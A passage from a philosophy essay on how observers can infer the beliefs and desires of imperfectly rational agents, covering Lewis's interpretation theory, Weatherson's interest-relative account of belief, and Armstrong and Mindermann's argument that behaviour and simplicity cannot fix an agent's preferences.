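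This follows from his definition of belief. If beliefs are the states that behave as folk psychology leads us to expect, then how rational a believer must be depends on how rational we ordinarily expect people to be, and we don't expect anyone to be an ideal maximiser. Elliott points out that Lewis warned against making people out to be too rational. That warning would make no sense if Lewis thought, as many philosophers have taken him to, that the correct interpretation makes a person as rational as possible. Supposing that the walker distrusted the forecast would make her out to be more rational. But we expect people in a hurry to forget umbrellas sometimes, so her leaving without one is not in itself a reason to suppose this.

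Lewis allows for two ways of being irrational. A person's mental states may have abnormal causes and effects, as in a man whose pain makes him snap his fingers and think about mathematics. Or the states may have normal causes and effects, and the person makes the mistakes that people normally make.

However, nobody has written down the relaxed standards. The formula is exact only for an ideal agent, and Lewis just sketched how to adapt it to real people. Cherniak's minimal rationality has the same gap. Both accounts let us say that the walker forgot, but neither includes a limit on how often she can forget before we should stop saying that she expected rain.

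### The defective calculator and deviant Karl

In postscripts to the 1974 paper, published in *Philosophical Papers* (1983), Lewis says he was wrong to consider Karl on his own. He compares people to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A 58C in a certain hardware state, S, has the number 6099241494 stored in register 17. S counts as storing that number because of what S does in machines of this model, such as making the number appear when someone recalls the register's contents.

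Now suppose one 58C comes out of the factory defective. It can still be in state S, but S doesn't have its usual effects. If we had only this machine, we would have no reason to say that S stores 6099241494. But S stores that number in 58Cs generally, so Lewis concludes that the defective machine also has it in register 17.

Lewis says the same about Karl, who may believe that he is a fool and want to be famous even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would attribute neither attitude to him. Karl might boast about his intelligence and hide from cameras, yet still be in the two physical states that, in people generally, are the belief that one is a fool and the desire for fame. To interpret Karl, we therefore need a scheme that assigns attitudes to the physical states of everyone of his kind. The best scheme is the one that conforms best to the principles overall, across people and times,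 and Karl has whatever attitudes it assigns to his states.

On this theory, beliefs are inner states that cause behaviour but can fail to do so. Lewis can therefore allow for a completely paralysed person with a rich mental life, and for a deceiver determined to act as if he had different beliefs, whatever happens, provided such cases are exceptional.

Suppose there is a brain state that people usually enter when they hear a forecast of rain. It usually leads them to shut the windows, to say "yes" when someone asks whether it will rain and, if they hate getting wet, to take an umbrella. If the forgetful walker was in that state at the door, she believed that it would rain, even though the state had no effect on what she did there. The doubter also left her umbrella, but she was not in that state. For Lewis, what the forgetful walker believed depends on which state she was in and what that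 state usually does in people, rather than on how readily a good interpretation may attribute behaviour to error, which seemed possible earlier.

The walker's own behaviour on other days shows what the state usually does in her, so we hardly need other people to interpret a single lapse. Other people matter more if she is always like this. Suppose the state never makes her take an umbrella or shut a window, and she says she has no idea when someone asks about the weather. On Lewis's theory, she may still believe that it will rain. Many people will find this hard to accept, because whether she expects rain seems to be a fact about her alone. Lewis took this objection seriously, but he also thought it wrong to say that a mental state must always have its usual effects, and he could see no way to respect both intuitions fully. In his compromise, the state is entirely inside her, but whether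 it is a belief about rain depends partly on other people.

The neighbour can't see into her brain, so he has to rely on generalisations about which beliefs usually accompany which behaviour. Elliott, in *Of Mice and Madmen*, points out that these can run from belief to behaviour or from behaviour to belief. Imagine 105 commuters who hate getting wet. A hundred of them expect rain, of whom 90 take umbrellas and 10 forget. The other five expect a dry day and leave theirs at home. People who expect rain typically take an umbrella, yet two-thirds of the people who leave without one expect rain. Elliott thinks a good scheme should make both sorts of generalisation true, as far as possible. Folk psychology would need to include some generalisations about forgetting, or the neighbour would draw the wrong conclusion about most of the people he saw without an umbrella.

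### Why fit is not enough

Even if we knew everything the walker would do on any evidence, many different sets of beliefs would still fit her behaviour. As Elliott notes, changes to an agent's beliefs and desires can cancel out, leaving her behaviour the same, which is why Anna and Bella made the same bets.

The doubter, for example, can be compared with a self-conscious walker who has a credence of 0.8 in rain and hates being seen with an umbrella on a dry day.

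| | Doubter | Self-conscious walker |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Cost of carrying an umbrella in the rain | 1 | 0.25 |
| Cost of carrying an umbrella in the dry | 1 | 4 |
| Cost of getting wet | 4 | 1 |
| Expected cost of taking it | 1 | 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1 |
| Expected cost of leaving it | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| The same costs after seeing a black cloud | Taking 1, leaving 1.71 | Taking 0.54, leaving 0.92 |

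Both women leave the umbrella behind on an ordinary morning and take it if they see a cloud. They would also make the same choice after any other evidence, provided they agree on how likely that evidence is if it rains and how likely it is if it stays dry. The self-conscious walker's credence in rain is four times the doubter's, and her utilities in the rain are a quarter of the doubter's. Her credence in a dry day is a quarter of the doubter's, and her utilities in the dry are four times the doubter's. So people whose differences in belief and desire offset one another may still choose alike after new evidence.

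Other reinterpretations are far stranger. Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, begins from the conviction that we can think about everything from cats and shoes to the furthest reaches of space and time. His bubble puzzle is about what entitles us to that conviction. Suppose a woman posts a present to her sister in Australia. Imagine a bubble around her and her immediate surroundings, large enough to contain everything she will ever do and everything that will ever reach her senses. We can construct a rival interpretation in three steps:

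1. Take each way the world might be, according to her, and replace it with one that is exactly the same inside the bubble and completely empty outside.
2. Give each new possibility the total credence of the possibilities it replaces.
3. Give it the average of their utilities, weighted by her credences.

According to the new interpretation, she is certain that there is no Australia and no sister. She likes pushing parcels into postboxes, especially if a certain voice then comes out of her telephone. Whatever she learns, each act has the same expected utility as it does under the ordinary interpretation, because all her acts and evidence lie inside the bubble. The new interpretation therefore satisfies the formula for fit equally well.

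Lewis concluded that we need further principles, which limit what it is reasonable to attribute to anyone. He mentioned three kinds of limit:

- Some basic desires make no sense. People's tastes vary, but nobody can intelligibly have a craving for a saucer of mud that serves no further purpose.
- People find some hypotheses plausible before they have any evidence, and others not, so an interpretation should give them sensible habits of learning from experience.
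- The contents of beliefs and desires should not be too artificial. Call something "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and finds it green, or if nobody does and it is blue. We should not interpret people as expecting emeralds to be grue. Nor should we interpret someone as wanting a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks.

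The requirement of sensible inductive habits seems to exclude the bubble. A reasonable person would not start out certain that the world stops just beyond whatever she will encounter, even though no evidence could ever count against that belief. The self-conscious walker is harder to exclude, because many people do feel silly carrying an umbrella in the sun. If the woman had seen a forecast of a 20 percent chance of rain, sensible learning would favour interpreting her as the doubter. If we don't know what forecast she saw, we can't tell. And if her evidence made either credence reasonable, the principles might leave no fact about which one she had.

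Lewis rejected that last possibility in 1974. He wrote that if someone proved that two quite different interpretations could satisfy every principle perfectly, this would show only that we had not yet found all the principles. His confidence is understandable in the case of the bubble, where one interpretation is absurd, but less so in the case of the two walkers, where both interpretations are ordinary and we have no independent reason to think a missing principle would rule one out.

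### Which population counts as the kind?

Karl belongs to many populations, including mammals, human beings and people from his village. In an earlier paper about pain, Lewis had favoured a population that includes us, includes the individual in question, does not make that individual exceptional, and forms a natural kind such as a species. These considerations can conflict. Suppose one person in ten inherits a brain in which the state we called expecting rain never leads to any precautions. Such a person is exceptional and expects rain if we compare her with humanity as a whole, but she is normal among people with the same inheritance, and the best scheme for that group might treat the state as idle imagining.

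Lewis accepts that in hard cases nothing settles which population to use, and that what the person believes is indeterminate to that extent. We could say that she believes only what all the eligible schemes assign to her, or, as he put it, "more daringly", that she believes everything any of them assigns. He also allows that human brains might turn out to differ so much that the only suitable kind for Karl consists of Karl himself and versions of him that might have existed. Comparison with other people would then be little help in working out the beliefs of anyone whose own behaviour conceals them.

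Even after we have chosen a population, there is a further problem. Elliott imagines six mice with five neurons each. Each neuron is of type a or b, and each mouse can be in mental state A or B, which typically cause different behaviour.

| Mouse | Type-a neurons | Behaviour | Obvious scheme | Rival scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Typical of A | A | A |
| 2 | 4 | Typical of A | A | A |
| 3 | 3 | Typical of A | A | B |
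| 4 | 2 | Typical of B | B | B |
| 5 | 1 | Typical of B | B | B |
| 6 | 0 | Typical of B | B | A |

In the rival scheme, mice 3 and 6 are exceptions. If we allow each group one exception, the rival is as good as the obvious scheme, and nothing settles which state mouse 3 is in. Similar swaps create the same doubt about every other mouse.

The human population is far larger, especially since Lewis includes people who might have existed, so moving one or two individuals between groups does not change what is typical. We could identify expecting rain with being in the usual brain state and not being this particular woman. She would then not expect rain, but the generalisations about people who do would still be true. Elliott argues that we could use this method to interpret anyone as having any consistent set of beliefs.

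One remedy is to prefer the scheme with the fewest exceptions. This gives the right result for the mice, but it implies that deviant Karl doesn't believe he is a fool, because a scheme that treats him as a special case always has one fewer exception. We could instead prefer schemes that use more natural physical states. Having mostly type-a neurons seems more natural than having five, four or none. But brains can rewire themselves after an injury, so the same belief might not correspond to one natural state in everybody, and nobody has a good account of what makes one brain state more natural than another. Elliott suggests that balancing the two remedies might work better than using either alone, and regards the problem as a reason to refine Lewis's theory rather than reject it. The refinement matters a great deal for imperfectly rational agents because the swaps depend on the same tolerance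 of exceptions that allows someone to have a belief she doesn't act on.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Comparing the forgetful walker with other people helps only if those people usually do better. If every 58C had the same fault, there would be no normal machines to compare them with. On Lewis's account, state S would then not store 6099241494 in any of them, whatever the designers had intended.

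Whether a mistake that everyone makes counts against their having the belief depends on how extensive it is and whether we already expect it. Folk psychology allows for forgetting, so the fact that everyone forgets things doesn't count against anyone's having beliefs. But psychologists had to discover that people neglect sample size, as in the question about the two hospitals. If folk psychology predicts that people take sample size into account, no human state has exactly the causes and effects that we ordinarily expect of beliefs about probability. Lewis would say that a state that comes close enough still deserves the name. But if everyone in the supposed state of expecting rain hung out the washing, opened the windows and told visitors to expect sunshine, it would not be a state of expecting rain. Lewis thought it was vague how close a state must come to deserve the name.

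Some shared errors produce the same behaviour as shared tastes. Suppose everyone drives instead of flying for a month after any widely reported plane crash. They may overestimate the risk of flying, or they may estimate it correctly but feel a dread that outweighs it, or they may think they ought to fly but fail to. Studying more people won't help, since they all do the same thing. Nor can we rule out any of the three explanations as unintelligible. Their other behaviour, such as how much life insurance they buy before a flight, might settle the matter. If it didn't, we would have to rely on the principles about what it is reasonable to attribute to people, which Lewis developed least.

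Elliott briefly suggests that we might define a state's role by its function instead of by what it usually does. A heart has the function of pumping blood even if it pumps badly. The beliefs of a whole species could then malfunction together, as a whole batch of calculators can. This would require an account of where beliefs get their functions, and Elliott leaves the idea for later.

### Combining the principles

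Anandi Hattiangadi raised a different difficulty in 2019, about Lewis's instruction to strike a balance. She treats his principles as voters who rank the possible interpretations of Karl. Ms Charity ranks them by how well his beliefs fit his evidence, Ms Rationalisation by how well they explain his behaviour, and Ms Naturalness by how natural their contents are. The correct interpretation is the one that best balances their three rankings.

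Elections can go wrong even when every voter is perfectly consistent. Suppose the voters rank three interpretations like this:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Charity | X | Y | Z |
| Ms Rationalisation | Y | Z | X |
| Ms Naturalness | Z | X | Y |

Two of the three rank X above Y, two rank Y above Z, and two rank Z above X, so whichever interpretation we choose, a majority ranks another above it. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings always gives a consistent result while also following every unanimous preference, comparing any two options only by how the voters rank those two, and giving no single voter the power to decide everything. If Lewis's principles are like voters, we can't assume that there is a best balance between them.

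Elliott agrees that the 1974 paper suggests this picture, but replies that the picture divides the theory in the wrong place. Ms Charity considers only Karl's actual evidence, and Ms Rationalisation only his actual behaviour. Neither considers what the doubter and the hardy walker would have done if they had seen a black cloud, which is what distinguishes them. No way of combining the votes could fix this, because the result can depend only on what at least one voter considers. In the later theory, a single principle of fit covers both evidence and behaviour. Elliott allows that we could still treat fit and the principles about reasonable attitudes as two voters, provided that fit comes first and the other principles mainly break ties.

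Putting fit first also removes most of the threat from Arrow's theorem. It lets one principle decide nearly everything, which is unobjectionable in interpretation, though giving one citizen that power in a vote would be unacceptable. Fit itself still involves trade-offs, because it covers perceptions and intentions as well as beliefs and desires, and a scheme might do well on some of these and badly on others. Elliott thinks this is very likely to leave some attitudes indeterminate, but unlikely to do so on a large scale. That is hard to check, because Lewis never said how to measure the fit of an imperfect scheme.

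## Belief relative to the agent's interests: Visser and Weatherson

Lewis wanted an interpretation to credit people with sensible ways of learning from experience, but what is sensible depends on what the learner can do. Real people can't revise all their credences whenever new evidence comes in, as an ideal agent would. *Interest-relative induction* (Visser 2016), an information technology thesis from Monash University, examines the foundations of Bayesian statistical inference, which means learning from data by updating credences. According to the abstract, Visser develops a more complete mathematical model of inductive inference that takes agents' limitations into account, and recommends better ways of designing inference algorithms. The abstract mentions no rule for inferring an agent's beliefs from its acts. A good model of limited learning could still help the woman's neighbour, who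 has to judge what she would have concluded from the forecast.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson also calls his theory interest-relative, but it is a different theory. It is about what it takes to believe or know something, and the interests are the believer's. They include any question she is currently trying to answer, whether or not anything practical depends on it.

### Taking something for granted

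Ramsey called beliefs the maps by which we steer. In the chapter on belief in *Knowledge* (2024), Weatherson develops the comparison using the street directory that most people in Melbourne kept in their cars when he was growing up. It was good for driving but not for hiking, because it left out some walking trails and showed almost nothing of the terrain. He thinks we change beliefs to suit the task much as we change maps. For example, he relies on the supply and demand graphs of introductory economics when he reads about a proposed minimum price for alcohol, but not when he thinks about the minimum wage.

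On this theory, believing something means being willing to use it as a starting point in working out what to do or think. That differs from having a high credence in it. Sully and Mack both support the Boston Red Sox, who won baseball's World Series in 2004. Each can choose one of two free bets on this year's Series:

- Bet A pays $50 if the Red Sox win.
- Bet B pays $60 if the winner is the team that won in 2004.

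Sully sees that B pays more if the Red Sox win and that both bets pay nothing if they don't, so he takes B. Mack wonders whether the famous win was in 2005. He decides it was very probably in 2004, which makes B very probably better, so he takes B too.

Sully used dominance reasoning, which means choosing an option because it is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better. He considered two possibilities, a Red Sox win this year and a Red Sox loss, and in both the team won in 2004. Mack also considered the possibility that the team didn't win in 2004. Weatherson regards these as very different psychological processes, neither of which is a rough version of the other.

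Every decision involves ignoring some possibilities. In *Knowledge, Bets and Interests*, Weatherson (2012) imagines a student, Dom, who denies that one bet is better than another, although it pays more in both of the situations his teacher has listed. Dom wants to add a third situation, in which a vengeful god is about to send everyone who chose the higher-paying bet to hell. Weatherson argues that we may leave out a possibility if and only if the person deciding knows that it isn't the case.

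His theory of belief has two conditions. A person believes p only if

1. there is some possible decision in which she would be disposed to take p for granted, and
2. for every question she is currently interested in, she is disposed to answer it in the same way whether or not she is asked to assume p.

Very roughly, he thinks that anyone who meets both conditions believes p. Answering "in the same way" means giving the same answer for the same reasons, except that p may be one of the reasons when she isn't asked to assume it. If someone asks Erwin how many full centuries have passed since the Battle of Agincourt, he recalls that it was in 1415 and says six. If the question begins "If the battle was in 1415", he again reasons from the date and says six.

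Suppose someone offers Erwin a bet that pays off if the battle was in 1415 and condemns all of humanity to eternal torment if it wasn't. He declines, because history books are sometimes wrong. If asked to assume the battle was in 1415, he would say he should accept. So while he is considering the bet, he doesn't believe the battle was in 1415. The second condition is limited to questions of current interest because we could invent a bet like this about nearly anything, and without that limit almost nobody would believe anything about history.

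This is a demanding notion of belief. A television pundit may say "I think Tranmere will win" about a football competition, meaning only that Tranmere is more likely to win than any other team. Weatherson doesn't count that as belief, because the pundit wouldn't plan anything on the assumption that Tranmere will win. Measuring someone's credences exactly wouldn't be enough to tell us what she believes either. A baseball fan may be exactly as confident that the Florida Marlins won the 2003 World Series as that a certain lottery ticket will lose. She believes the Marlins won if she would use that as a premise, for example when counting how many times teams from their league won in that decade. But she doesn't believe the ticket will lose if she would never ignore the chance of it winning.

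### Low stakes and high stakes

In *how do interests matter?*, Friedman (2026) sets out a standard pair of cases from this literature. Lois is driving home on a Friday with a cheque to deposit, and sees a long queue at the bank. She remembers finding the bank open on a Saturday a few weeks ago, so she decides to come back tomorrow. If it is closed, she can deposit the cheque on Monday. Hiram has the same evidence about the bank, but if his cheque isn't deposited by Monday morning, he will default on his mortgage and lose his house.

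Stopping now is the safe option for both of them, with some utility S. Coming back tomorrow has utility S + G if the bank is open, where G is the gain from missing the queue, and S − L if it is closed. If the credence that it will be open is p, coming back has the greater expected utility when

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p / (1 − p) > L / G.

Suppose both have credence 0.95 (odds of 19 to 1) that the bank will be open tomorrow, and that avoiding the queue has utility 1.

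| | Lois | Hiram |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the bank is closed (L) | 5 | 10,000 |
| L / G | 5 | 10,000 |
| Best choice, given odds of 19 to 1 | Come back tomorrow | Stop now |
| Best choice, assuming the bank will be open | Come back tomorrow | Come back tomorrow |

Lois should do the same thing whether or not she assumes that the bank will be open, so she can meet both conditions for believing that it will be if she reasons from that assumption. If Hiram answers correctly, he would answer differently on the assumption that the bank will be open, so he doesn't believe that it will be. He could take it for granted in this decision only if his credence that the bank will be open were above about 0.9999.

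In Weatherson's view, the odds affect belief, but the amount at stake does not. A loss of 10 pence would have the same effect as Hiram's loss if the possible gain were a thousandth of a penny. In practice high stakes usually bring long odds, since few gains are large enough to balance the loss of a house.

The same thing can happen to the woman with the umbrella. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.02 on both Monday and Tuesday, and carrying the umbrella has a disutility of 1. On Monday a soaking would have a disutility of 4, so the expected disutility of leaving the umbrella is 0.02 × 4 = 0.08, and she leaves it. On Tuesday she is carrying the only copy of a manuscript, and a soaking would have a disutility of 200. The expected disutility of leaving the umbrella is now 4, so she takes it. She can believe on Monday that it will stay dry, but she doesn't believe this on Tuesday, although her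 credence is the same. A neighbour who saw only the umbrella might wrongly suppose that the forecast had got worse.

An interpreter who attributes to people whatever their evidence supports would also go wrong, because Lois and Hiram have the same evidence. Crispin Wright finds it absurd that a person could come to know something without further investigation, just because less now depends on it. Weatherson (2024), in *Changes*, replies that knowledge can depend on things other than the knower's evidence even if interests are irrelevant. For instance, a reader buys a history book from a shop that also has a copy in which a misprint reverses the outcome of a trial. She gets the accurate copy only because she happened to see it first. Plausibly, she doesn't know how the trial ended, but would have known if there had been no misprinted copies. The example answers Wright's general point that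 the same evidence should bring the same knowledge, but it doesn't show that having a mortgage can affect what someone knows.

### Losing a belief or setting it aside

It may seem more natural to say that Hiram still believes the bank will be open, but that the stakes are too high for him to rely on it. Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder defend a view of this kind, on which believing something involves a default disposition to treat it as true in reasoning, and high stakes can override the disposition without removing it. Their example is Stella, who is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam. Someone offers her a bet in which she wins a penny if it is and dies if it isn't. They find it implausible that the offer would stop her from believing something so obvious.

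Weatherson's reply is that the following claims can't all be true:

1. Stella believes that steel is stronger than Styrofoam.
2. She believes that if it is, taking the bet will win her a penny and cost her nothing.
3. If she believes both of these things and considers the matter, she will conclude that taking the bet will win her a penny and cost her nothing.
4. She prefers a penny to nothing.
5. If she draws that conclusion and has that preference, she will take the bet.
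6. She won't take the bet.

The example stipulates the second and fourth claims, and everyone agrees that the sixth is true if Stella is rational. Rejecting the third would mean that she fails to draw a very simple inference, and rejecting the fifth would mean that she refuses something she wants and believes to be free. Weatherson admits that rejecting the first isn't very intuitive, but thinks it is the least bad choice.

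The argument depends on Stella being rational. A less rational person might well believe that she would win a penny and lose nothing, yet be too frightened to take the bet, like the visitor trembling on the Skywalk. Even for rational people, the disagreement makes little difference to what an observer should expect. On both views, Stella declines the bet, and once the offer is gone she treats steel as stronger than Styrofoam, as she did before.

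Weatherson also allows for people whose beliefs don't respond to their interests. Stubbie uses the street directory for hiking and simple supply and demand graphs for every forecast, although he knows there are excellent reasons to be more flexible. Because he starts from what they show every time, he does believe it, and his mistake is in holding on to that belief. So if Hiram drove past the bank, he might, like Stubbie, have taken it for granted that the bank would be open, or he might have forgotten about the mortgage.

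If Stubbie did change his mind when a great deal of money was at stake, Weatherson would say that the shock had caused him to lose a belief. In ordinary people, he thinks, a change of interests is part of the change of belief rather than its cause, because they switch back easily, switch at predictable points, and feel little when they do. He is less confident of this than of most of his other claims, and reasonably so, because a change with an outside cause could also be easy to reverse, predictable and unnoticed.

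### From outputs to inputs

A person's deliberation starts from inputs and ends in outputs, which are her choices and conclusions. Weatherson used to identify beliefs with something we could compute from the outputs. In a simplified version of this earlier theory, someone believed p if her credence in p was above 0.5 and assuming p didn't change her answers to the questions that interested her. He took her to be an expected utility maximiser, so asking what to do was just asking which option had the greatest expected utility.

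One problem was that this made belief too easy. Someone relaxing by a stream may have few questions on his mind, none of them about dice. His credence that the next roll of a die will be 1, 2, 3 or 4 is two-thirds, and assuming that it will be makes no difference to anything he is thinking about. The earlier theory implies that he believes this, though he knows there is a one in three chance that it is false. The newer theory avoids this result because he would never simply ignore the chance of a 5 or a 6.

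In other cases the earlier theory made belief too hard. David needs a can of chickpeas and can reach two cans equally easily. He assumes that both are in date, though each has the same tiny chance of being out of date, so they have the same expected utility. If he supposes that the first can is in date, it becomes very slightly better than the second, so on the earlier theory he doesn't believe that the first can is in date. If he supposes that both are in date, they are equally good again. The earlier theory therefore lets him believe that both cans are in date without believing that the first one is. Weatherson (2024), in *Ties*, credits Adam Zweber, and separately Charity Anderson and John Hawthorne, with showing that a natural interest-relative theory of knowledge has this sort of consequence.

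His solution is to distinguish the question of which can to take from the question of which choice has the greatest expected utility. David can answer the first question by just taking a can, without concluding that it is better than the other. He can believe that the first can is in date if he is asking only that question, but not if he is asking the second. This saves the theory from an absurd result, but an observer who sees David put a can in his basket cannot tell which question he was asking.

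People who reason in odd ways give us the clearest reason to look at inputs. Ross and Schroeder describe someone who needlessly divides the possibilities according to a fact irrelevant to her choice. Suppose that the woman, deciding about her umbrella, considers four cases: rain with Paris as the capital of France, rain with some other city as the capital, and the same two for a dry day. She gives the cases without Paris a tiny credence and adds everything up correctly. Because she has treated the capital of France as an open question, Ross and Schroeder conclude that she doesn't believe it is Paris while she is reasoning like this, and Weatherson agrees. We could never tell this from her decision about the umbrella, since someone who thought only about the weather would decide the same way.

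He says that if people were perfectly rational, we could often compute their inputs from their outputs. When people are not perfectly rational, the two can be "arbitrarily far apart", and what they believe then depends on the inputs. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who walks along a highway because the nicer path through the park doesn't occur to her. If we assumed that she had weighed every option, we might infer that she thinks the park is closed.

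The forgetful walker may also have believed that it would rain. If the neighbour had asked "If it's going to rain, what should you take?", she would have said "my umbrella", which is not how she settled the question at the door. She seems to fail the second condition, but Weatherson allows for occasions when a person misses the relevance of something she believes and would see it if the question reminded her. A one-off error of this kind doesn't count against the belief, because the condition concerns what she is disposed to do. He doesn't say how many errors are too many, which matters for people like Ben, who drove to the closed bridge two days running.

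### What a choice can show

Sully and Mack both chose bet B, so an observer can't tell from the choice alone which of them took the 2004 win for granted. The observer might notice that Mack hesitated, or could cut B's prize to $50.10. Suppose Mack is 99 percent sure of the date, and thinks that any other team that might have won in 2004 has no chance this year. B is then worth 0.99 × $50.10, or about $49.60, in the cases where A is worth $50, so Mack will choose A. Someone who still takes the date for granted will choose B.

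But the new offer can change what Sully takes for granted. He would now be risking $50 to gain 10 cents, and at odds of 500 to 1 a sensible person may start to wonder about the date. If he chooses A, we learn that he isn't taking the date for granted now, but he may have done so a minute earlier. Bets at long odds help measure high credences, but on Weatherson's theory they can also remove the belief that an observer hoped to find.

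People can also fail to switch when they should. In a game described by Friedman, a player picks one of two sentences, says whether it is true, and wins $50 if she is right. The red sentence is "Two plus two equals four" and the blue one is "The Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415". Anisa, who read the date in a reliable history book last night, picks the blue sentence and says it is true. If her credence in the date is 0.99, this is worth $49.50 on average, while calling the red sentence true is worth $50. An observer who assumed that she maximises expected utility would conclude that she is as certain of the date as that two plus two equals four. Weatherson thinks she took the date for granted when she should have treated it as merely probable, in which case her credence in it may be quite ordinary.

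An observer who knows this much can still learn a lot from how a mistake fits with the person's other choices. Weatherson (2024), in *Rationality*, a later chapter of the same book, describes Coraline, who has also read that the Battle of Agincourt was in 1415. She accepts a bet that pays her $1 if the date is right and costs her X dollars if it is wrong, where X is a number in a sealed envelope. She saw a few minutes ago that the number was a billion, but for some reason she is now convinced that it is 10. If we knew the number and assumed that she did too, we would infer that her odds on the date were better than a billion to one. Three further offers would help us choose between this explanation and others.

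| Possible explanation | $50 or X dollars | The same bet on some other well-supported fact | A bet on the battle with a stated loss of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks X is 10 | Takes the $50 | Accepts | Declines |
| She is far too sure about the battle | Takes X | Declines | Accepts |
| The prospect of losing a billion never makes her stop and think | Takes X | Accepts | Accepts |

In Weatherson's example, she takes the $50, accepts the same bet on other subjects, and as far as we know is sensible about the battle when the envelope isn't involved. So her mistake came from her belief about the envelope. He acknowledges that finding the source of a mistake is much harder when a person has several failings at once. For example, if we replaced the envelope with something else, she might have a strange belief about that too.

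He suggests understanding the credences of imperfectly rational people in the same way. Someone has a credence of about 0.6 in a claim if she generally behaves as a perfectly rational person with that credence would, and if most of the exceptions come from something other than her attitude to that claim. On this account, people who break Savage's axioms can still have credences, and Neth (2023) agrees in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory* that they do. The account is close to Lewis's near-enough rationality and just as vague about how many exceptions are too many. It also requires the observer to explain the exceptions, which requires already knowing some of the person's other beliefs.

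Even careful behaviour is ambiguous evidence of what an agent believes. A surgeon on her way into the operating theatre looks at the chart again to see which kidney to remove. Weatherson agrees with Jessica Brown, who devised the case, that the surgeon may already know it is the left one, and on his theory she must then also believe it. He holds that people sometimes have good reason not to use everything they know, just as a court may exclude a known fact from a trial. But Hiram would also check whether the bank was open tomorrow if he could, and he is supposed to have lost his belief. Friedman finds it hard to see what distinguishes the surgeon from people in his position. An observer faces the same difficulty, because someone who checks may have stopped taking the answer for granted or may just be following a good rule.

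If beliefs are inputs, we might find them by looking inside the agent. This seems possible for the simple poker programs described in *Figuring out what Alice wants part II*. One folds because it aims to win and rates its chances as poor, and another folds because it aims to lose and rates its chances as good. Their moves are the same, but their code differs. To read the code this way, though, we have to decide what its parts stand for. One part clearly measures the strength of the hand, since its value rises as the hand improves, but the article warns that the method relies too heavily on such interpretations. Requiring that a system's inner states, read as credences, change as they should when new evidence arrives may not be a strict enough test. According to McGregor and colleagues, the formal conditions for such a reading are relatively weak, so many systems that nobody would credit with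 beliefs may pass.

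## A proof that behaviour and simplicity are not enough

Alice's poker programs also appear in an appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, where Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann use them to illustrate what we might learn by looking inside an agent. Their main results concern an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation but can't look inside it. This observer can't work out what the agent wants or how rational it is. They argue that preferring simpler explanations won't help him.

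### Policy, reward and planner

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent with three functions:

- The policy π gives the act that the agent would choose in each situation.
- The reward function R gives a number from −1 to 1 for each act in each situation. It represents what the agent wants.
- The planner p turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all the agent's reasoning, including its biases.

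The agent's behaviour comes from applying its planner to its reward function:

π = p(R)

A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if together they produce it. The policy specifies what the agent would do in every situation, including those that never arise. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy and how the world responds to each act. The observer can therefore already predict everything the agent will do, and would learn nothing more by watching it for longer. The only remaining task is to divide the policy into a planner and a reward function.

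Suppose the woman with the umbrella has this policy:

| Morning | What she does |
|---|---|
| Black cloud, phone silent | Takes the umbrella |
| Black cloud, phone rings as she is leaving | Leaves the umbrella |
| Clear sky | Leaves the umbrella |

Most of us would say that she hates getting wet and that the phone makes her forget. In other words, her reward function penalises getting wet, and her planner maximises reward unless something distracts her.

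### Any desires fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. They call the proof trivial. One planner produces the woman's policy whatever reward function it receives. With this planner, she might hate getting wet, love getting wet, or have a passion for stamps that she never acts on. Her policy therefore excludes no reward functions, only planners that could never produce it, such as one that always takes the umbrella.

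Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves some doubt about what even a perfectly rational agent wants. Some of this doubt is harmless. For example, doubling all the rewards doesn't change which actions are best. Some of it disappears if we watch the agent in enough different environments. But if we don't know the agent's planner, doubt remains however much we observe, because a planner that ignores the reward can match any further behaviour.

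This matters to anyone who wants to help. Suppose the neighbour is deciding whether to run after the woman with her umbrella. One option gives her a reward of 1 and the other −1, but he doesn't know which is which. The wrong choice leaves her 2 worse off than the right one, and tossing a coin leaves her 1 worse off on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that he can't guarantee a better result than the coin toss. Whatever he does, there is some reward function under which his choice falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

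### Three degenerate explanations

Some compatible pairs are so uninformative that Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. They are easy to construct for the woman's policy:

| Planner | Reward function | What this says about her |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows the policy | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts as she does anyway |
| Picks the act with the greatest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy recommends, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does |
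| Picks the act with the smallest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy recommends, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants to do |

If we interpret her as a perfect maximiser, she left her umbrella behind because she prefers going without one under a black cloud when her phone has just rung, not because she forgot it.

Economists know a version of this trick for choices that involve chance. Suppose the woman takes her umbrella on 90 percent of cloudy mornings, and her planner follows the softmax rule, which makes the probability of an act proportional to *e* raised to the power of its reward. If we set the reward for taking the umbrella to ln 0.9, or about −0.11, and the reward for leaving it to ln 0.1, or about −2.30, the rule gives these probabilities exactly. Rawat and Rust point out that such a reward function always fits perfectly but can fail to predict what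 people would do in a changed environment. If the city put a roof over every street, a woman who carried an umbrella to stay dry would stop carrying it, while the fitted reward implies that she would still take it. If we then saw her stop, we could adjust the reward to fit that too.

### Looking for the simplest explanation

Scientists also meet cases in which many theories fit all the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. We might hope that the degenerate pairs are complicated by this measure, but they aren't. The proof goes as follows:

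1. If we have a program for any compatible pair, we can obtain the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. This takes one short extra instruction.
2. If we have a program for the policy, we can build each degenerate pair with another short instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy recommends and 0 for anything else".
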